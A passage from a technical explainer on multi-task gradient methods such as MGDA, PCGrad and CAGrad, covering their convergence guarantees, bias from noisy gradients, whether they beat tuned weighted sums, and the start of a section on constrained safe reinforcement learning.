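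At (1, 2), where the two bowl-shaped losses have the running example's gradients, a fixed weighted sum with 29% of the weight on loss 1 would take the same direction as PCGrad, but not elsewhere. At (1, 0), the gradients are (8, −2) and (5, −3), which do not conflict. There, g1's share rises to 50% under PCGrad and 41% under Nash-MTL, stays near 31% under CAGrad with c = 0.5, and falls to zero under MGDA.

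## Do these methods converge, and to what?

Convergence involves three questions: whether the parameters settle, how many steps that takes, and whether the result is a desirable trade-off. In the earlier example with losses θ² and (θ − 1)², MGDA converges quickly, but it can end at either extreme of the Pareto front, depending on where it starts.

Most convergence theorems for these methods address the first two questions. Many also assume exact gradients, while real training uses noisy ones.

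### MGDA with exact gradients

Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, worked out how fast MGDA converges when the gradients are exact and the curvature of every loss is bounded. At each iteration, the algorithm tries a step size and keeps halving it until every loss falls enough.

For losses of any shape, the argument is short. Each iteration lowers every loss by at least C|v|², where v is the shortest weighted average of the gradients and C is a positive constant that depends on the curvature. Suppose that one of the losses starts at F0 and can never fall below Fmin. Its total decrease over k iterations is then at most F0 − Fmin, so at least one of those iterations must have had

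|v|² ≤ (F0 − Fmin) / (Ck).

The smallest |v| in the first k steps therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so halving the guaranteed value takes four times as many steps. This result requires only one of the losses to have a lower limit.

Convex losses allow stronger results, and strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, allow the strongest.

| Losses | What the theorem measures | Guarantee after k steps |
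|---|---|---|
| Any shape | smallest length of v so far | proportional to 1/√k |
| Convex | gap in a weighted loss between the current point and the final one | proportional to 1/k |
| Strongly convex | distance to the final point | proportional to r^k, with r below 1 |

Ordinary gradient descent on a single loss has the same three rates, but with several losses the guarantees are less informative. The first row measures closeness to Pareto stationarity, which does not measure how low the losses are. In the second row, the weights are averages of those MGDA chose during the run, so we can't know in advance which weighted loss the guarantee covers. The "final point" is wherever the run ends up, and in both convex cases Fliege and colleagues assume that the parameters converge to such a point.

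*Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) shows that, without convexity, any method using only gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps on some problems to bring |v| below a small number ε. MGDA's guarantee matches this bound, so no such method can improve on its rate in general.

For strongly convex losses, any gradient method needs at least on the order of √κ log(1/ε) steps in the worst case, where κ is the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. MGDA's guarantee has κ in place of √κ, a hundredfold difference if κ is 10,000. Accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum, attains this limit when run on a weighted sum with fixed weights. So in the worst case, using a fixed weighted sum reaches some Pareto-stationary point as fast as any gradient method can. Gradient manipulation may still be faster on particular problems, but these bounds give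 no general reason to expect it.

Bounded curvature is a questionable assumption for neural networks. Work on "generalised smoothness" relaxes it by letting the curvature grow with the length of the gradient. Extending this to several losses takes extra work, because a weighted sum of losses with this property need not have it. The gradients can cancel at a point where the curvatures do not, which leaves the sum sharply curved even though its gradient is short. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) points out this difficulty and proves that MGDA still converges under the weaker assumption.

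### Where PCGrad stops

Yu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for PCGrad with two convex losses. If the step size t is at most 1/M, where M limits how fast the gradient of the summed loss can change, PCGrad converges to one of two things:

- the minimum of the sum, or
- a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite.

Both outcomes follow from how much a single step achieves. When the gradients conflict at an angle φ, the PCGrad sum has an inner product of (1 − cos²φ)(|g1|² + |g2|²) with the plain sum, and a squared length of (1 − cos²φ)|g1 − g2|². Allowing for the most curvature that M permits, the step lowers the summed loss by at least

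½t(1 − cos²φ)|g1 + g2|².

If the summed loss has a minimum, it cannot fall forever, so this quantity must approach zero. Either the sum of the unmodified gradients goes to zero, which for convex losses means the run has reached the minimum, or the cosine between them approaches −1. The formula also implies that progress can be very slow when the cosine is only close to −1.

A point with exactly opposite gradients is Pareto stationary, but it can be a poor solution. One example is the pair of losses L1 = θ² and L2 = 100(θ − 1)². If training starts at θ = −1 and takes very small steps, the gradients agree until θ passes 0 and then conflict. PCGrad stops at any conflict when there is only one parameter, so it stops just past 0, where the sum of the losses is about 100. The lowest possible sum is about 0.99, at θ = 0.99. Replacing 100 with a larger number widens this gap, without limit.

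Yu and colleagues reply that this should rarely matter in practice. Training uses noisy gradients, and two noisy vectors with millions of entries are unlikely to be exactly opposite. Their learning curves also showed no sign of the slow progress that a cosine near −1 would cause. Noise keeps the parameters moving, but not necessarily towards the lowest sum.

### Where CAGrad stops

With c below 1, CAGrad can stop only at stationary points of the average loss, as noted earlier, which is also where plain averaging stops. The reason is that its update d must stay within c|g0| of the average gradient g0, and therefore

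d · g0 = |g0|² + (d − g0) · g0
≥ |g0|² − |d − g0||g0| ≥ (1 − c)|g0|².

This is positive wherever the average gradient is not zero.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a rate. With a small enough step size t, each step lowers the average loss by at least ½t(1 − c²)|g0|². Adding up the steps shows that the sum of |g0|² over the whole run is at most

2(starting average loss − lowest possible average loss) / (t(1 − c²)).

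When c is below 1, the average gradient in CAGrad must shrink towards zero. Liu and colleagues describe this as convergence to a minimum of the average loss, but without convexity their theorem shows only stationarity. For c of 1 or more, they prove only that any point where CAGrad stops is Pareto stationary. Chen, Li and colleagues extend the result to user-set weights in a recent variant for language models, showing that its limit points are stationary for the user's weighted loss.

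Setting c = 0 gives the bound for plain gradient descent. The bound is a third larger with c = 0.5 and more than five times as large with c = 0.9, so the theorem gives no reason to expect CAGrad to converge faster. Any advantage CAGrad has over averaging must come from converging faster in practice than the bound suggests, or from reaching a better stationary point.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the first kind, a modified version of Yu and colleagues' two-parameter valley problem. They ran each method with Adam from five starting points. With the plain average, two of the five runs got stuck before reaching a stationary point, jumping back and forth between the walls of the valley without advancing along its floor. All runs with MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad reached the Pareto set, but MGDA and PCGrad stopped as soon as they got there, at points that depended on where they started.

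### How noise biases the step

In ordinary training, a stochastic gradient is wrong at any given step but right on average. A weighted sum of stochastic gradients is also right on average if the weights are fixed, but not if the program computes the weights from the same noisy gradients.

Suppose that there is one parameter, that g1 is always 1, and that g2 is 3 or −1 with equal chance. Both gradients average 1, so the true MGDA direction is 1. But the program sees only the samples:

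- When g2 is 3, the shortest weighted average of 1 and 3 is 1, with all the weight on g1.
- When g2 is −1, the gradients cancel at equal weights, and the result is 0.

Both true gradients are 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1. The sampled direction averages only 0.5 because the weight on g2 depends on the noise in g2. The weight is 0 when g2 comes out high and ½ when it comes out low, so only the low values of g2 affect the direction.

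*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the bias to the two-objective formula for MGDA's weights. The noisy gradients appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the average of the weights computed from them generally differs from the weights computed from the average gradients. Liu and Vicente measured the bias on two artificial objectives, each an average over 3,000 data points. It shrank as the batches grew and disappeared when every batch contained all the data.

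Bias can also move the point where training settles. This is worse than halving the step, which a larger step size could offset. Suppose both objectives have the same loss, ½θ², so that both true gradients equal θ and there is no trade-off. At each step, the data add one of three equally likely pairs of errors to the two gradients: (2, −1), (−1, 2) or (−1, −1). The errors in each gradient average to zero.

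At θ = 1, the program sees gradients of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (0, 0). The shortest weighted average is zero every time, so MGDA stops, although both losses are lowest at θ = 0. At θ = 0.5, the samples are (2.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 2.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). MGDA's directions are 0, 0 and −0.5, so on average it moves away from the minimum and back towards θ = 1. With small steps, the methods settle at these points:

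| Method | Settles at | Each loss there |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | θ = 0 | 0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | θ = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| MGDA | θ = 1 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | θ = 1 | 0.5 |

Smaller steps don't help, because the average direction is wrong. CAGrad's theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes exact gradients. The example is unfavorable to PCGrad, which discards both gradients when they conflict in a one-parameter problem, and the errors are deliberately lopsided. But it shows that noise alone can create conflicts between objectives that agree completely, and that resolving those conflicts can do lasting harm.

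According to *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023), Zhou and colleagues (2022) first analysed the failure of MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad to converge with noisy gradients, and proposed a fix. Fernando and colleagues saw the same failure when they added random noise to the gradients in the two-parameter valley problem. With noise, all three methods missed the Pareto front from some of the five starting points, whereas MGDA with exact gradients reached it from all five.

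### Growing the batches

The most direct fix is to reduce the noise as training goes on. Liu and Vicente's stochastic multi-gradient method is MGDA with sampled gradients, and their convergence proof requires the average error in each gradient to shrink at least as fast as the step size. Because the error in a batch average falls with the square root of the batch size, the batch must grow in proportion to k if the step size falls as 1/√k, and in proportion to k² if the step size falls as 1/k. In the second case, the batch is a million times its original size after 1,000 steps.

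In return, the method has rates like those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, 1/k for strongly convex losses and 1/√k for convex ones. These rates again apply to a gap in a weighted loss whose weights emerge during the run. Liu and Vicente admit that this gap is not guaranteed to be positive. To get a firmer result for strongly convex losses, they also assume that the weights during the run are already a good guide to the final ones.

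They also assume that MGDA's weights change only gradually as the gradients change. Fernando and colleagues object that this assumption fails at Pareto-stationary points, which the method is meant to approach. With one parameter and gradients of 0.01 and −0.01, for example, MGDA gives each a weight of one half. If the second gradient changes by only 0.02, to −0.03, the weight on the first jumps to three quarters.

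*Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, a 2026 note subtitled "A Proof by AI", improves the guaranteed convergence rate for the original version of the method, which requires growing batches. That requirement is the main obstacle to using it on large networks. In reinforcement learning, it would mean running the agent for longer and longer between updates.

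Liu and Vicente's second algorithm lets the user choose a trade-off after it has run. It keeps a list of solutions, takes several noisy steps from each, adds the results to the list and deletes any that are dominated. The list gradually approximates the whole Pareto front. Liu and Vicente applied the algorithm to classifiers trained on data from several sources, treating each source's error as a separate objective.

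### Tracking the gradients

MoCo, short for multi-objective gradient with correction, keeps the batch size fixed and averages over time instead. For each objective it stores a running estimate y of the gradient. At each step, the program:

1. computes a noisy gradient h for every objective and replaces y by y − β(y − h), where β is a small positive number;
2. moves the weights a little towards the ones that make the weighted average of the stored estimates shortest;
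3. steps against that weighted average.

With β = 0.01, averaging would cut the noise in each gradient estimate to about 7% of its original size if the parameters stayed fixed. Because the parameters change during training, the estimates lag behind the true gradients, and the parameters must change slowly enough to keep this lag small. MoCo must also store one vector as large as the model for every objective.

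Step 2 includes a small penalty on uneven weights, which removes the need to assume that MGDA's weights change gradually. Fernando and colleagues could then prove convergence to Pareto stationarity for nonconvex losses with a fixed batch size, assuming bounded gradients and curvature.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on whether the losses are also assumed to stay within fixed limits during training. Without that assumption, the average of |v|² over K steps falls only as K^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many steps. With it, the rate improves to K^(−1/2), and halving the bound takes four times as many steps. This is the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on a single nonconvex loss, so the repair brings the method back to the rate that a fixed weighted sum already has.

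On the 10 robot-arm tasks, MoCo had a success rate of 75%, slightly above PCGrad's but below CAGrad's 83%. Adding MoCo's correction to CAGrad raised its rate to 86%. Fernando and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction helps other methods too, but the gain is smaller than CAGrad's standard error, which was 4.5 percentage points with five runs per method. On street scenes, MoCo did 9.90% worse than separate networks, while CAGrad did 11.64% worse. On indoor photographs, the two were practically tied, at 0.16% and 0.20%.

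### Smoothing the weights

Zhou and colleagues' fix, CR-MOGM (correlation-reduced stochastic multi-objective gradient manipulation), averages the weights instead of the gradients. At each step, it computes new weights from the current noisy gradients, mixes a small share of them into a moving average, and uses that average to combine the gradients. The noise in the current gradients then has little influence on the weights applied to them, which removes most of the correlation that causes the bias. CR-MOGM also needs far less memory than MoCo, because it stores one number per objective instead of one vector.

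In the example with two copies of ½θ², any weights that don't depend on the current noise give an average direction of θ, so the run settles at the minimum, 0. The average weights can still differ from those MGDA would compute from exact gradients. Smoothing makes each update close to an unbiased step on some slowly changing weighted loss, but minimizing that loss may not protect every objective.

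*Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024) gives CR-MOGM's rate as K^(−1/4), while the survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues says that it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach an error of ε. The two agree if the first refers to the length of v and the second to its square; otherwise, the second rate is faster. *PSMGD* (2024) notes that papers in this field measure convergence in similar but slightly different ways. CR-MOGM's analysis, like the one behind MoCo's faster rates, assumes that the loss values are bounded.

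PSMGD (periodic stochastic multi-gradient descent) smooths the weights in the same way but recomputes them only at intervals. Its proven convergence rates match the best existing ones, so reusing the same weights for several steps slows convergence little, at least in the worst case.

### Using independent samples

Noise also causes error by making gradients look longer than they are. MGDA computes its weights from the inner products between the gradients, including each gradient's product with itself, and gives long gradients less weight. In the first noise example, g2 is 3 or −1, so its square averages (9 + 1)/2 = 5, whereas the square of the true gradient is 1.

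MoDo, the multi-objective gradient with double sampling algorithm, draws two independent samples of data and multiplies a gradient from one by a gradient from the other. Because the errors are independent, the product is right on average. MoDo uses these products to adjust the weights on the objectives slightly, with step size γ, instead of solving for the best weights outright. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) proposes the method and reports a better convergence rate than MoCo's without assuming that the losses are bounded. MoDo requires a second set of gradients at each step.

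SDMGrad, the method from *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, also uses double sampling to get an unbiased direction, but runs an inner loop to find the weights.

### What avoiding conflict costs on new data

Settling at a good point on the training data is of limited use if the model then does badly on new data. Chen, Fernando and colleagues study both together. They measure how far a model is from Pareto stationarity by |v|, as before, but compute it for the whole population that the data come from. This splits into two parts:

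- the optimisation error, which is |v| on the training data;
- the generalisation error, which is the difference between |v| on the population and |v| on the training data.

A third quantity is the distance between the method's average update and the direction MGDA would take with exact gradients on the training data. When this distance is small, the method avoids conflict well.

MoDo's step size γ controls the optimisation error, the generalisation error and the distance from the conflict-avoiding direction. With γ = 0, the weights never change and MoDo is a fixed weighted sum. With a large γ, the weights follow the gradients closely and MoDo behaves like MGDA. According to the theory, fast-changing weights bring the update closer to the conflict-avoiding direction but can increase the generalisation error. Fixed weights limit the optimisation and generalisation errors, but the update never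 approaches the conflict-avoiding direction.

The link to generalisation is algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model, and stable methods do about as well on new data as on their training data. With fixed weights, replacing an example affects the model only through the gradients, but adaptive weights also change in response, and this second effect builds up over the run. Chen, Fernando and colleagues conclude that following the conflict-avoiding direction may prevent a method from reaching the best possible population error, which falls as 1/√n with n training examples.

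The two-parameter valley problem illustrates the trade-off, now with separate losses for the training data and the population. MGDA reached the training data's Pareto front from every starting point, while a fixed weighted sum got stuck from some. But MGDA's solution could have a higher population error than the point where the weighted sum got stuck. With a carefully tuned γ, MoDo reached the front at a point that also had a low population error.

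However, the trade-off concerns Pareto stationarity, and a model can be exactly Pareto stationary while doing badly on one of its objectives, as in the earlier example with losses x² and y². The theory doesn't establish whether the model has a low average loss on new data or balances its objectives in a way its users would accept, so researchers have to test both experimentally.

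## Do they beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

The papers that proposed PCGrad, CAGrad and MGDA for deep networks all reported better results than existing methods, often including a plain sum of the losses, but that sum usually had equal weights. A fairer comparison would search for good weights and tune the learning rate (the step size) and regularisation specifically for the weighted sum. Regularisation covers techniques such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. In 2022, two groups made the comparison fairer in some of these ways, and in both cases most of the reported gains disappeared.

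### Two tests from 2022

Kurin and colleagues trained on an equally weighted sum and added standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task learning. The sum then matched or beat the specialised methods on image benchmarks and in reinforcement learning. On CelebA, its average error was 9.1%, compared with 9.07% for PCGrad, 9.02% for gradient sign dropout and 9.78% for MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues' retest on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks matters most, because PCGrad's original advantage there was so large. The plain sum did about as well as the specialised methods, which suggests that much of the original gap came from a weak baseline. Any remaining difference is hard to measure because they show the success rates only in graphs and give the number of runs on the 50-task set as ten in one place and five in another.

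Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. Their main experiments trained a network to translate from English into two languages at once. They set the weights by sampling, so a weight of 0.3 on French meant that about 30% of the examples in each batch were French. For each language pair, they ran the weighted sum 54 times, once for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates. They also tuned the learning rates of the specialised methods, which included MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm, and trained them using Adam with the same batch size and number of training steps.

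| Benchmark | Objectives | Settings searched | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 6 learning rates | 589 |
| Cityscapes | 2 | 7 learning rates × 10 weight decays | 1,960 |
| CelebA | 40 | 9 learning rates × 7 weight decays | 1,008 |
| MultiMNIST | 2 | 8 learning rates × 5 dropout rates | 720 |

Every specialised method ended on the front that the weighted sums had traced out, both for French with Chinese and for French with German. Xin and colleagues had chosen a small network to increase competition between the languages, which should have favoured the specialised methods. They also recorded the weights that PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm computed during training. In most runs these weights barely changed, so the methods were in effect optimising a fixed weighted sum.

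On Cityscapes, the weighted sums formed the Pareto front, and the specialised methods did significantly worse. The weights mattered a great deal because the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times larger than the loss for estimating depth. Most of the best models gave pixel labelling less than 20% of the weight. Xin and colleagues therefore disagree with Kurin and colleagues about whether equal weights are enough, at least when the losses have very different scales.

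### Why published results disagree

CelebA has been a standard benchmark for these methods, and the published error rates are hard to reconcile.

| Average error on CelebA (%) | Plain sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| Chen, Luong and colleagues | 8.71 | 10.82 | 8.72 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
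| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |

MGDA's error ranges from 8.25% to 10.82%, so it is either the best method in the table or the worst. The last two rows suggest that some of this spread may come from reporting validation error instead of test error. Validation images are used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so a model's error on them tends to look too low. For the plain sum, validation and test error differed by half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between the plain sum and PCGrad in any study that reports both. Xin and colleagues note that many published figures resemble the validation results from their own experiments.

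The other reason is the learning rate. Researchers often try only three values, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches, each starting from a slightly different value, and compared their best results. The standard deviation of these results was six to seven times as large as the variation from rerunning the best setting with different random seeds. Averaging over more seeds therefore cannot correct a comparison in which one method happened to be given a better set of learning rates.

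### Are the methods regularisers?

To explain their results, Kurin and colleagues suggest that many specialised methods may work partly as regularisers. Yu and colleagues had suggested the same for PCGrad after their own image experiments. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at a Pareto-stationary point before the total loss reaches its minimum, much like early stopping. PCGrad's random projection order and the random choices in sign dropout add noise to the updates, which can also limit overfitting. If the gains come from these effects, regularisers that need less compute should provide them too.

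Xin and colleagues doubt that the methods regularise well. Their evidence comes from a network trained on about 41 million French examples and only 610,000 Romanian ones. On new sentences there was no trade-off between the two languages, because a sampling ratio of about 3 to 7 gave the best result for both. Only the weighted sum reached that result. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. Performance depended mainly on how strongly training regularised the smaller language, so a method that regularises well should have done well.

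The two views are compatible if the specialised methods regularise but nobody can control by how much. Searching over weights can find the right amount of regularisation. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) found that when joint training with tuned weights beat separate networks on new data, it generally did not beat them on the training data, so the choice of weights was itself acting as a regulariser.

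### What a search over weights can miss

Hu and colleagues proved that in some small linear networks, no weights select certain balanced trade-offs. Xin and colleagues' 2022 experiments showed no sign of such gaps, but they were poorly suited to detecting them. In Hu and colleagues' networks with one hidden unit, gaps appear only with three or more tasks, and three of Xin and colleagues' four benchmarks have only two. The fourth, CelebA, has 40, but they score it by the average error, which is close to what an equally weighted sum minimises. A balanced solution that no weights can reach would not stand out on that measure.

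Royer and colleagues acknowledge the same theoretical limit and say they have not seen it cause problems in practice. They tested up to eight tasks, but they also ranked methods by average performance. The gap the theory predicts therefore remains largely untested in large networks.

A more practical objection is the time the search takes. In the translation experiments, a step of MGDA took about 2.4 times as long as a step of the weighted sum, so six MGDA runs, one per learning rate, take about as long as 14 ordinary runs, compared with the 54 needed to map the front. The gap widens with more objectives, because the size of a full grid of weights grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

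However, the 54 runs give the user a range of trade-offs to choose from, while MGDA gives one that the user did not choose. Xin and colleagues show that the ranking of methods depends on which trade-off is wanted. If French counts for 90% of the score and Chinese for 10%, MGDA beats PCGrad and GradNorm, but if the languages count equally, both beat MGDA. For any weighting of the score, a weighted sum with a suitable sampling rate did at least as well as all three.

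There are also cheaper ways to search. Royer and colleagues used population-based training, which works as follows:

1. It trains 12 models in parallel, each with different weights on the objectives.
2. Every few epochs, it ranks the models on held-out data and replaces the worst with copies of the best.
3. It changes the copies' weights slightly at random, and training continues.

They then trained a new model with the weights this process found, so the whole search took roughly 13 runs regardless of the number of objectives. They also found that the ranking of different weights changed little between small and large networks of the same family, so one could search on a small network first.

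They tested the result on DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They treated each style as an objective. On CelebA, they grouped the 40 attributes into eight tasks. They tried three learning rates for every method and averaged the best setting's results over two seeds.

| Training method | DomainNet accuracy (%) | CelebA accuracy (%) |
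|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.78 | 91.23 |
| Searched weights | 48.01 | 91.28 |
| PCGrad | 42.78 | 91.18 |
| CAGrad | 42.82 | 91.27 |

The DomainNet result is lopsided, but Royer and colleagues point out that PCGrad and CAGrad were not designed for objectives that differ only in the style of the input. On CelebA, the methods are practically tied. The searched weights in that column come from a refined version of the search, and the basic version reached 91.21%, slightly below equal weights. Trying only three learning rates is also the kind of sparse search that Xin and colleagues warn about, so the CelebA differences are too small to rank the methods.

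More recent work has not reversed this conclusion. *AutoScale* (2025) describes weighted sums as matching or beating specialised methods in many large experiments, and treats the computation needed to find the weights as the main open problem. It proposes finding good weights within a single training run, using the kinds of measurement that specialised methods rely on, and then using an ordinary weighted sum.

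Some gains remain when the baseline has its own learning rate. For example, UPGrad still beat the plain average on satellite images. But Quinton and Rey found no clear lead on their other five datasets, so the advantage is not dependable.

### Does conflict cause the harm?

PCGrad and similar methods are based on the assumption that conflicting gradients harm joint training. If so, models whose gradients conflict more often should perform worse after training. Royer and colleagues measured the share of gradient pairs that conflicted in each epoch while training with equal weights.

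Models with a very high share of conflicts tended to perform poorly, for example early in training. Below that level, the share of conflicts did not predict performance. Conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training, while the loss kept falling. This is expected near a Pareto-stationary point, where the gradients cancel, so frequent conflict can mean that training has almost finished.

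The effect of model size is stronger evidence. As the networks grew, joint training improved relative to training separate networks, and for some pairs of DomainNet styles it went from worse to better. Gradients conflicted about as often at every size, so the frequency of conflict can't explain why joint training hurts small networks more. Limited capacity is an obvious alternative explanation.

The learning rate and batch size had a much larger effect on how often gradients conflicted. On Taskonomy, a large set of indoor images with seven tasks, changing the learning rate produced over 25 times as much variance in the share of conflicts as changing the network's width. A measured conflict rate therefore depends heavily on the training settings, not only on the objectives.

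The average gradient conflict over a run may still help to decide which objectives should share a network, even if correcting conflict at every step achieves little. In DomainNet, quick line drawings conflicted with the other styles far more than those styles conflicted with each other, and the line drawings were also the outlier in joint training.

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, asked whether gradient conflict is specific to multi-task training. They compared the angles between the gradients of two tasks on the same image with the angles between the gradients of two images for the same task. The angles varied about as much in both cases. On Cityscapes, the range between tasks fell entirely within the range between images, although on CelebA it was mostly the other way round. A network trained on one task also gets many conflicting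 gradients from its own examples, and averaging them usually works.

The difference was clearer for gradient lengths, which were consistently less similar between tasks than between images, by about the same amount throughout training. This suggests a problem that fixed weights can solve. It also fits the geometry of two objectives, where PCGrad changes the direction of the plain sum only if the conflicting gradients differ in length.

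Differences in gradient length may not explain the harm from joint training either. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) compared language networks that have a separate output part for each task with networks that write every answer as text. The networks with separate outputs had more similar gradient lengths on one collection of tasks and less similar lengths on another, while the angles between gradients hardly differed between the two designs. Yet joint training helped or hurt both designs to a similar degree on both collections, so neither length nor angle accounted for the harm.

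### What Adam changes

Most of these methods produce a vector that the training program passes to Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so entries that are usually large don't lead to larger steps.

At the first step, Adam has no gradient history, so this division leaves only the sign of each entry. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the plain average is (1.5, 0.5), PCGrad gives (1, 1.5) when averaged, and MGDA gives (0.15, 0.77). All the entries are positive, so Adam takes the same first step for all three, in the direction (−1, −1). The methods differ only once the running averages have built up.

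Adam can also undo a method's protection. Suppose the second gradient is (−1, 0.5). PCGrad's sum is then (0.8, 2.1), and a step against it improves both objectives. But Adam's first step is again against (1, 1), whose inner product with the second gradient is −0.5, so objective 2 gets worse. The guarantees described so far hold for steps directly against the combined vector, but not in general for Adam's steps.

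Elich and colleagues show that Adam partly removes the effect of a loss's scale. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. Multiplying a loss by 100 makes both 100 times larger, so the step stays the same. This holds only for parameters that only one task uses. In the shared part of the network, the larger loss still dominates the combined gradient.

One study compared two optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, by training networks on Cityscapes and on indoor photographs. It ran about nine methods of combining the losses with both optimisers, each at ten learning rates. On Cityscapes, every Pareto-optimal model came from Adam. On the indoor photographs, Adam produced 27 of the 34 Pareto-optimal models across two network designs. With Adam, equal weights gave a Pareto-optimal result in three of the four combinations of dataset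 and network.

The optimiser also changed which method did best. For one network on Cityscapes, uncertainty weighting did best with Adam and CAGrad did best with momentum. Two papers that use different optimisers can therefore rank the same methods differently even if both are correct.

The two-parameter valley problem was sensitive in the same way. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 in the runs where the plain average got stuck. Elich and colleagues reran the code from three starting points and counted the steps until every run reached the lowest average loss.

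| Learning rate, with Adam | Equal weights | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 709 steps | 802 steps |
| 0.01 | 9,015 steps | 11,239 steps |
| 0.001 | not within 100,000 steps | 57,700 steps |

Equal weights were slightly faster at the two larger learning rates. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, equal weights failed at every learning rate and CAGrad succeeded at some. The difficulty CAGrad was built for is real, but on this problem a better learning rate for Adam also solves it.

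AdaTask modifies Adam to keep separate running averages for each task, so it rescales each task's gradient before adding them, including in the shared layers. In Elich and colleagues' tests, it beat ordinary Adam with equal weights in almost every comparison. They tried ten learning rates for the baseline but never searched over its task weights, so the gain could come from balancing the tasks, which good fixed weights might also achieve.

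### The price of separate gradients

Methods that compare gradients normally need a backward pass for each objective, while a weighted sum needs one. In the translation experiments, which had two objectives, the speed fell from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. On CelebA, which has 40 objectives, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than the plain sum.

The same computing time can be used to train a larger network instead. Xin and colleagues made their translation network four times as deep and trained it on weighted sums at 5.5 steps per second, still faster than MGDA on the small network. Unlike any of the specialised methods, the deeper network improved the whole front, so it was better whatever the relative importance of the two languages.

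Royer and colleagues found that memory was a tighter limit than time. Each stored gradient has one entry for each shared parameter. At four bytes per entry, one gradient for a network the size of the small translation model, with 120 million parameters, takes about half a gigabyte, and 40 gradients take about 19 gigabytes. Smaller batches free memory, but batch size also affects how often gradients conflict, which is the problem the method is meant to correct.

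There are several ways to lower the cost, each of which gives something up:

- Sener and Koltun's shortcut of taking gradients with respect to the shared representation saves the extra passes through the shared layers, but the resulting step can harm an objective.
- Comparing gradients at a single layer, as GradNorm usually does, saves both time and memory. But Royer and colleagues found that conflicts behave differently from layer to layer, so one layer may not represent the rest.
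- Quinton and Rey's way of finding the inner products without storing the gradients saves memory but not the extra computation.
- Watching only the losses avoids separate gradients altogether. FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimization), which Liu, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2023, belongs to this group. Elich and colleagues class it with dynamic weight averaging, as a method that sets the weights from how fast each loss is changing and then makes one backward pass on the weighted total.

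A method that uses only the losses cannot predict that a step will harm an objective. It can adjust only after that objective's loss has fallen too slowly or risen. This may be enough to correct slow drifts in balance, but it does not protect an objective from harm at any single step.

Gradient manipulation adds the least computation and memory use when there are only two objectives, such as one for reward and one for safety. It then requires a second backward pass and storage for a second gradient. The search over weights that it might replace is also smallest in this case, since there is only one ratio to tune. Xin and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning, where the agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from.

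## How does reinforcement learning keep a safety cost under a limit?

People who train an agent often want as much reward as possible while the cost stays under a limit, rather than a particular ratio of reward to safety. The simulated robot, for example, may take at most 25 speeding steps per episode. Safe reinforcement learning usually includes such a limit in the problem as a constraint.

### Policy gradients

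A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, meaning each situation the agent can be in. The agent can't differentiate through the world around it, but it can estimate how to change the policy from its own experience. The policy gradient is the average, over the states and actions that the agent meets, of

(total reward following the action) × (gradient of the action's log-probability).

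A step along this gradient makes an action more likely if a lot of reward tends to follow it. Programs usually replace the first factor with the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. This reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. The safety gradient g_c, the direction that lowers cost, is computed from the same experience by replacing reward with cost and reversing the sign.

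Suppose that a robot makes a single choice at the start of each episode. If it runs fast, the episode brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 50. If it runs slowly, the reward is 4 and the cost is 0. A policy that chooses to run fast with probability p has an expected reward of 4 + 6p and an expected cost of 50p. If one parameter sets p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the two gradients are

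g_r = 6p(1 − p) and g_c = −50p(1 − p).

One is positive and the other negative, so for any p between 0 and 1 they point in exactly opposite directions.

### A limit is not a trade-off

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement-learning problem with a limit on expected cost:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

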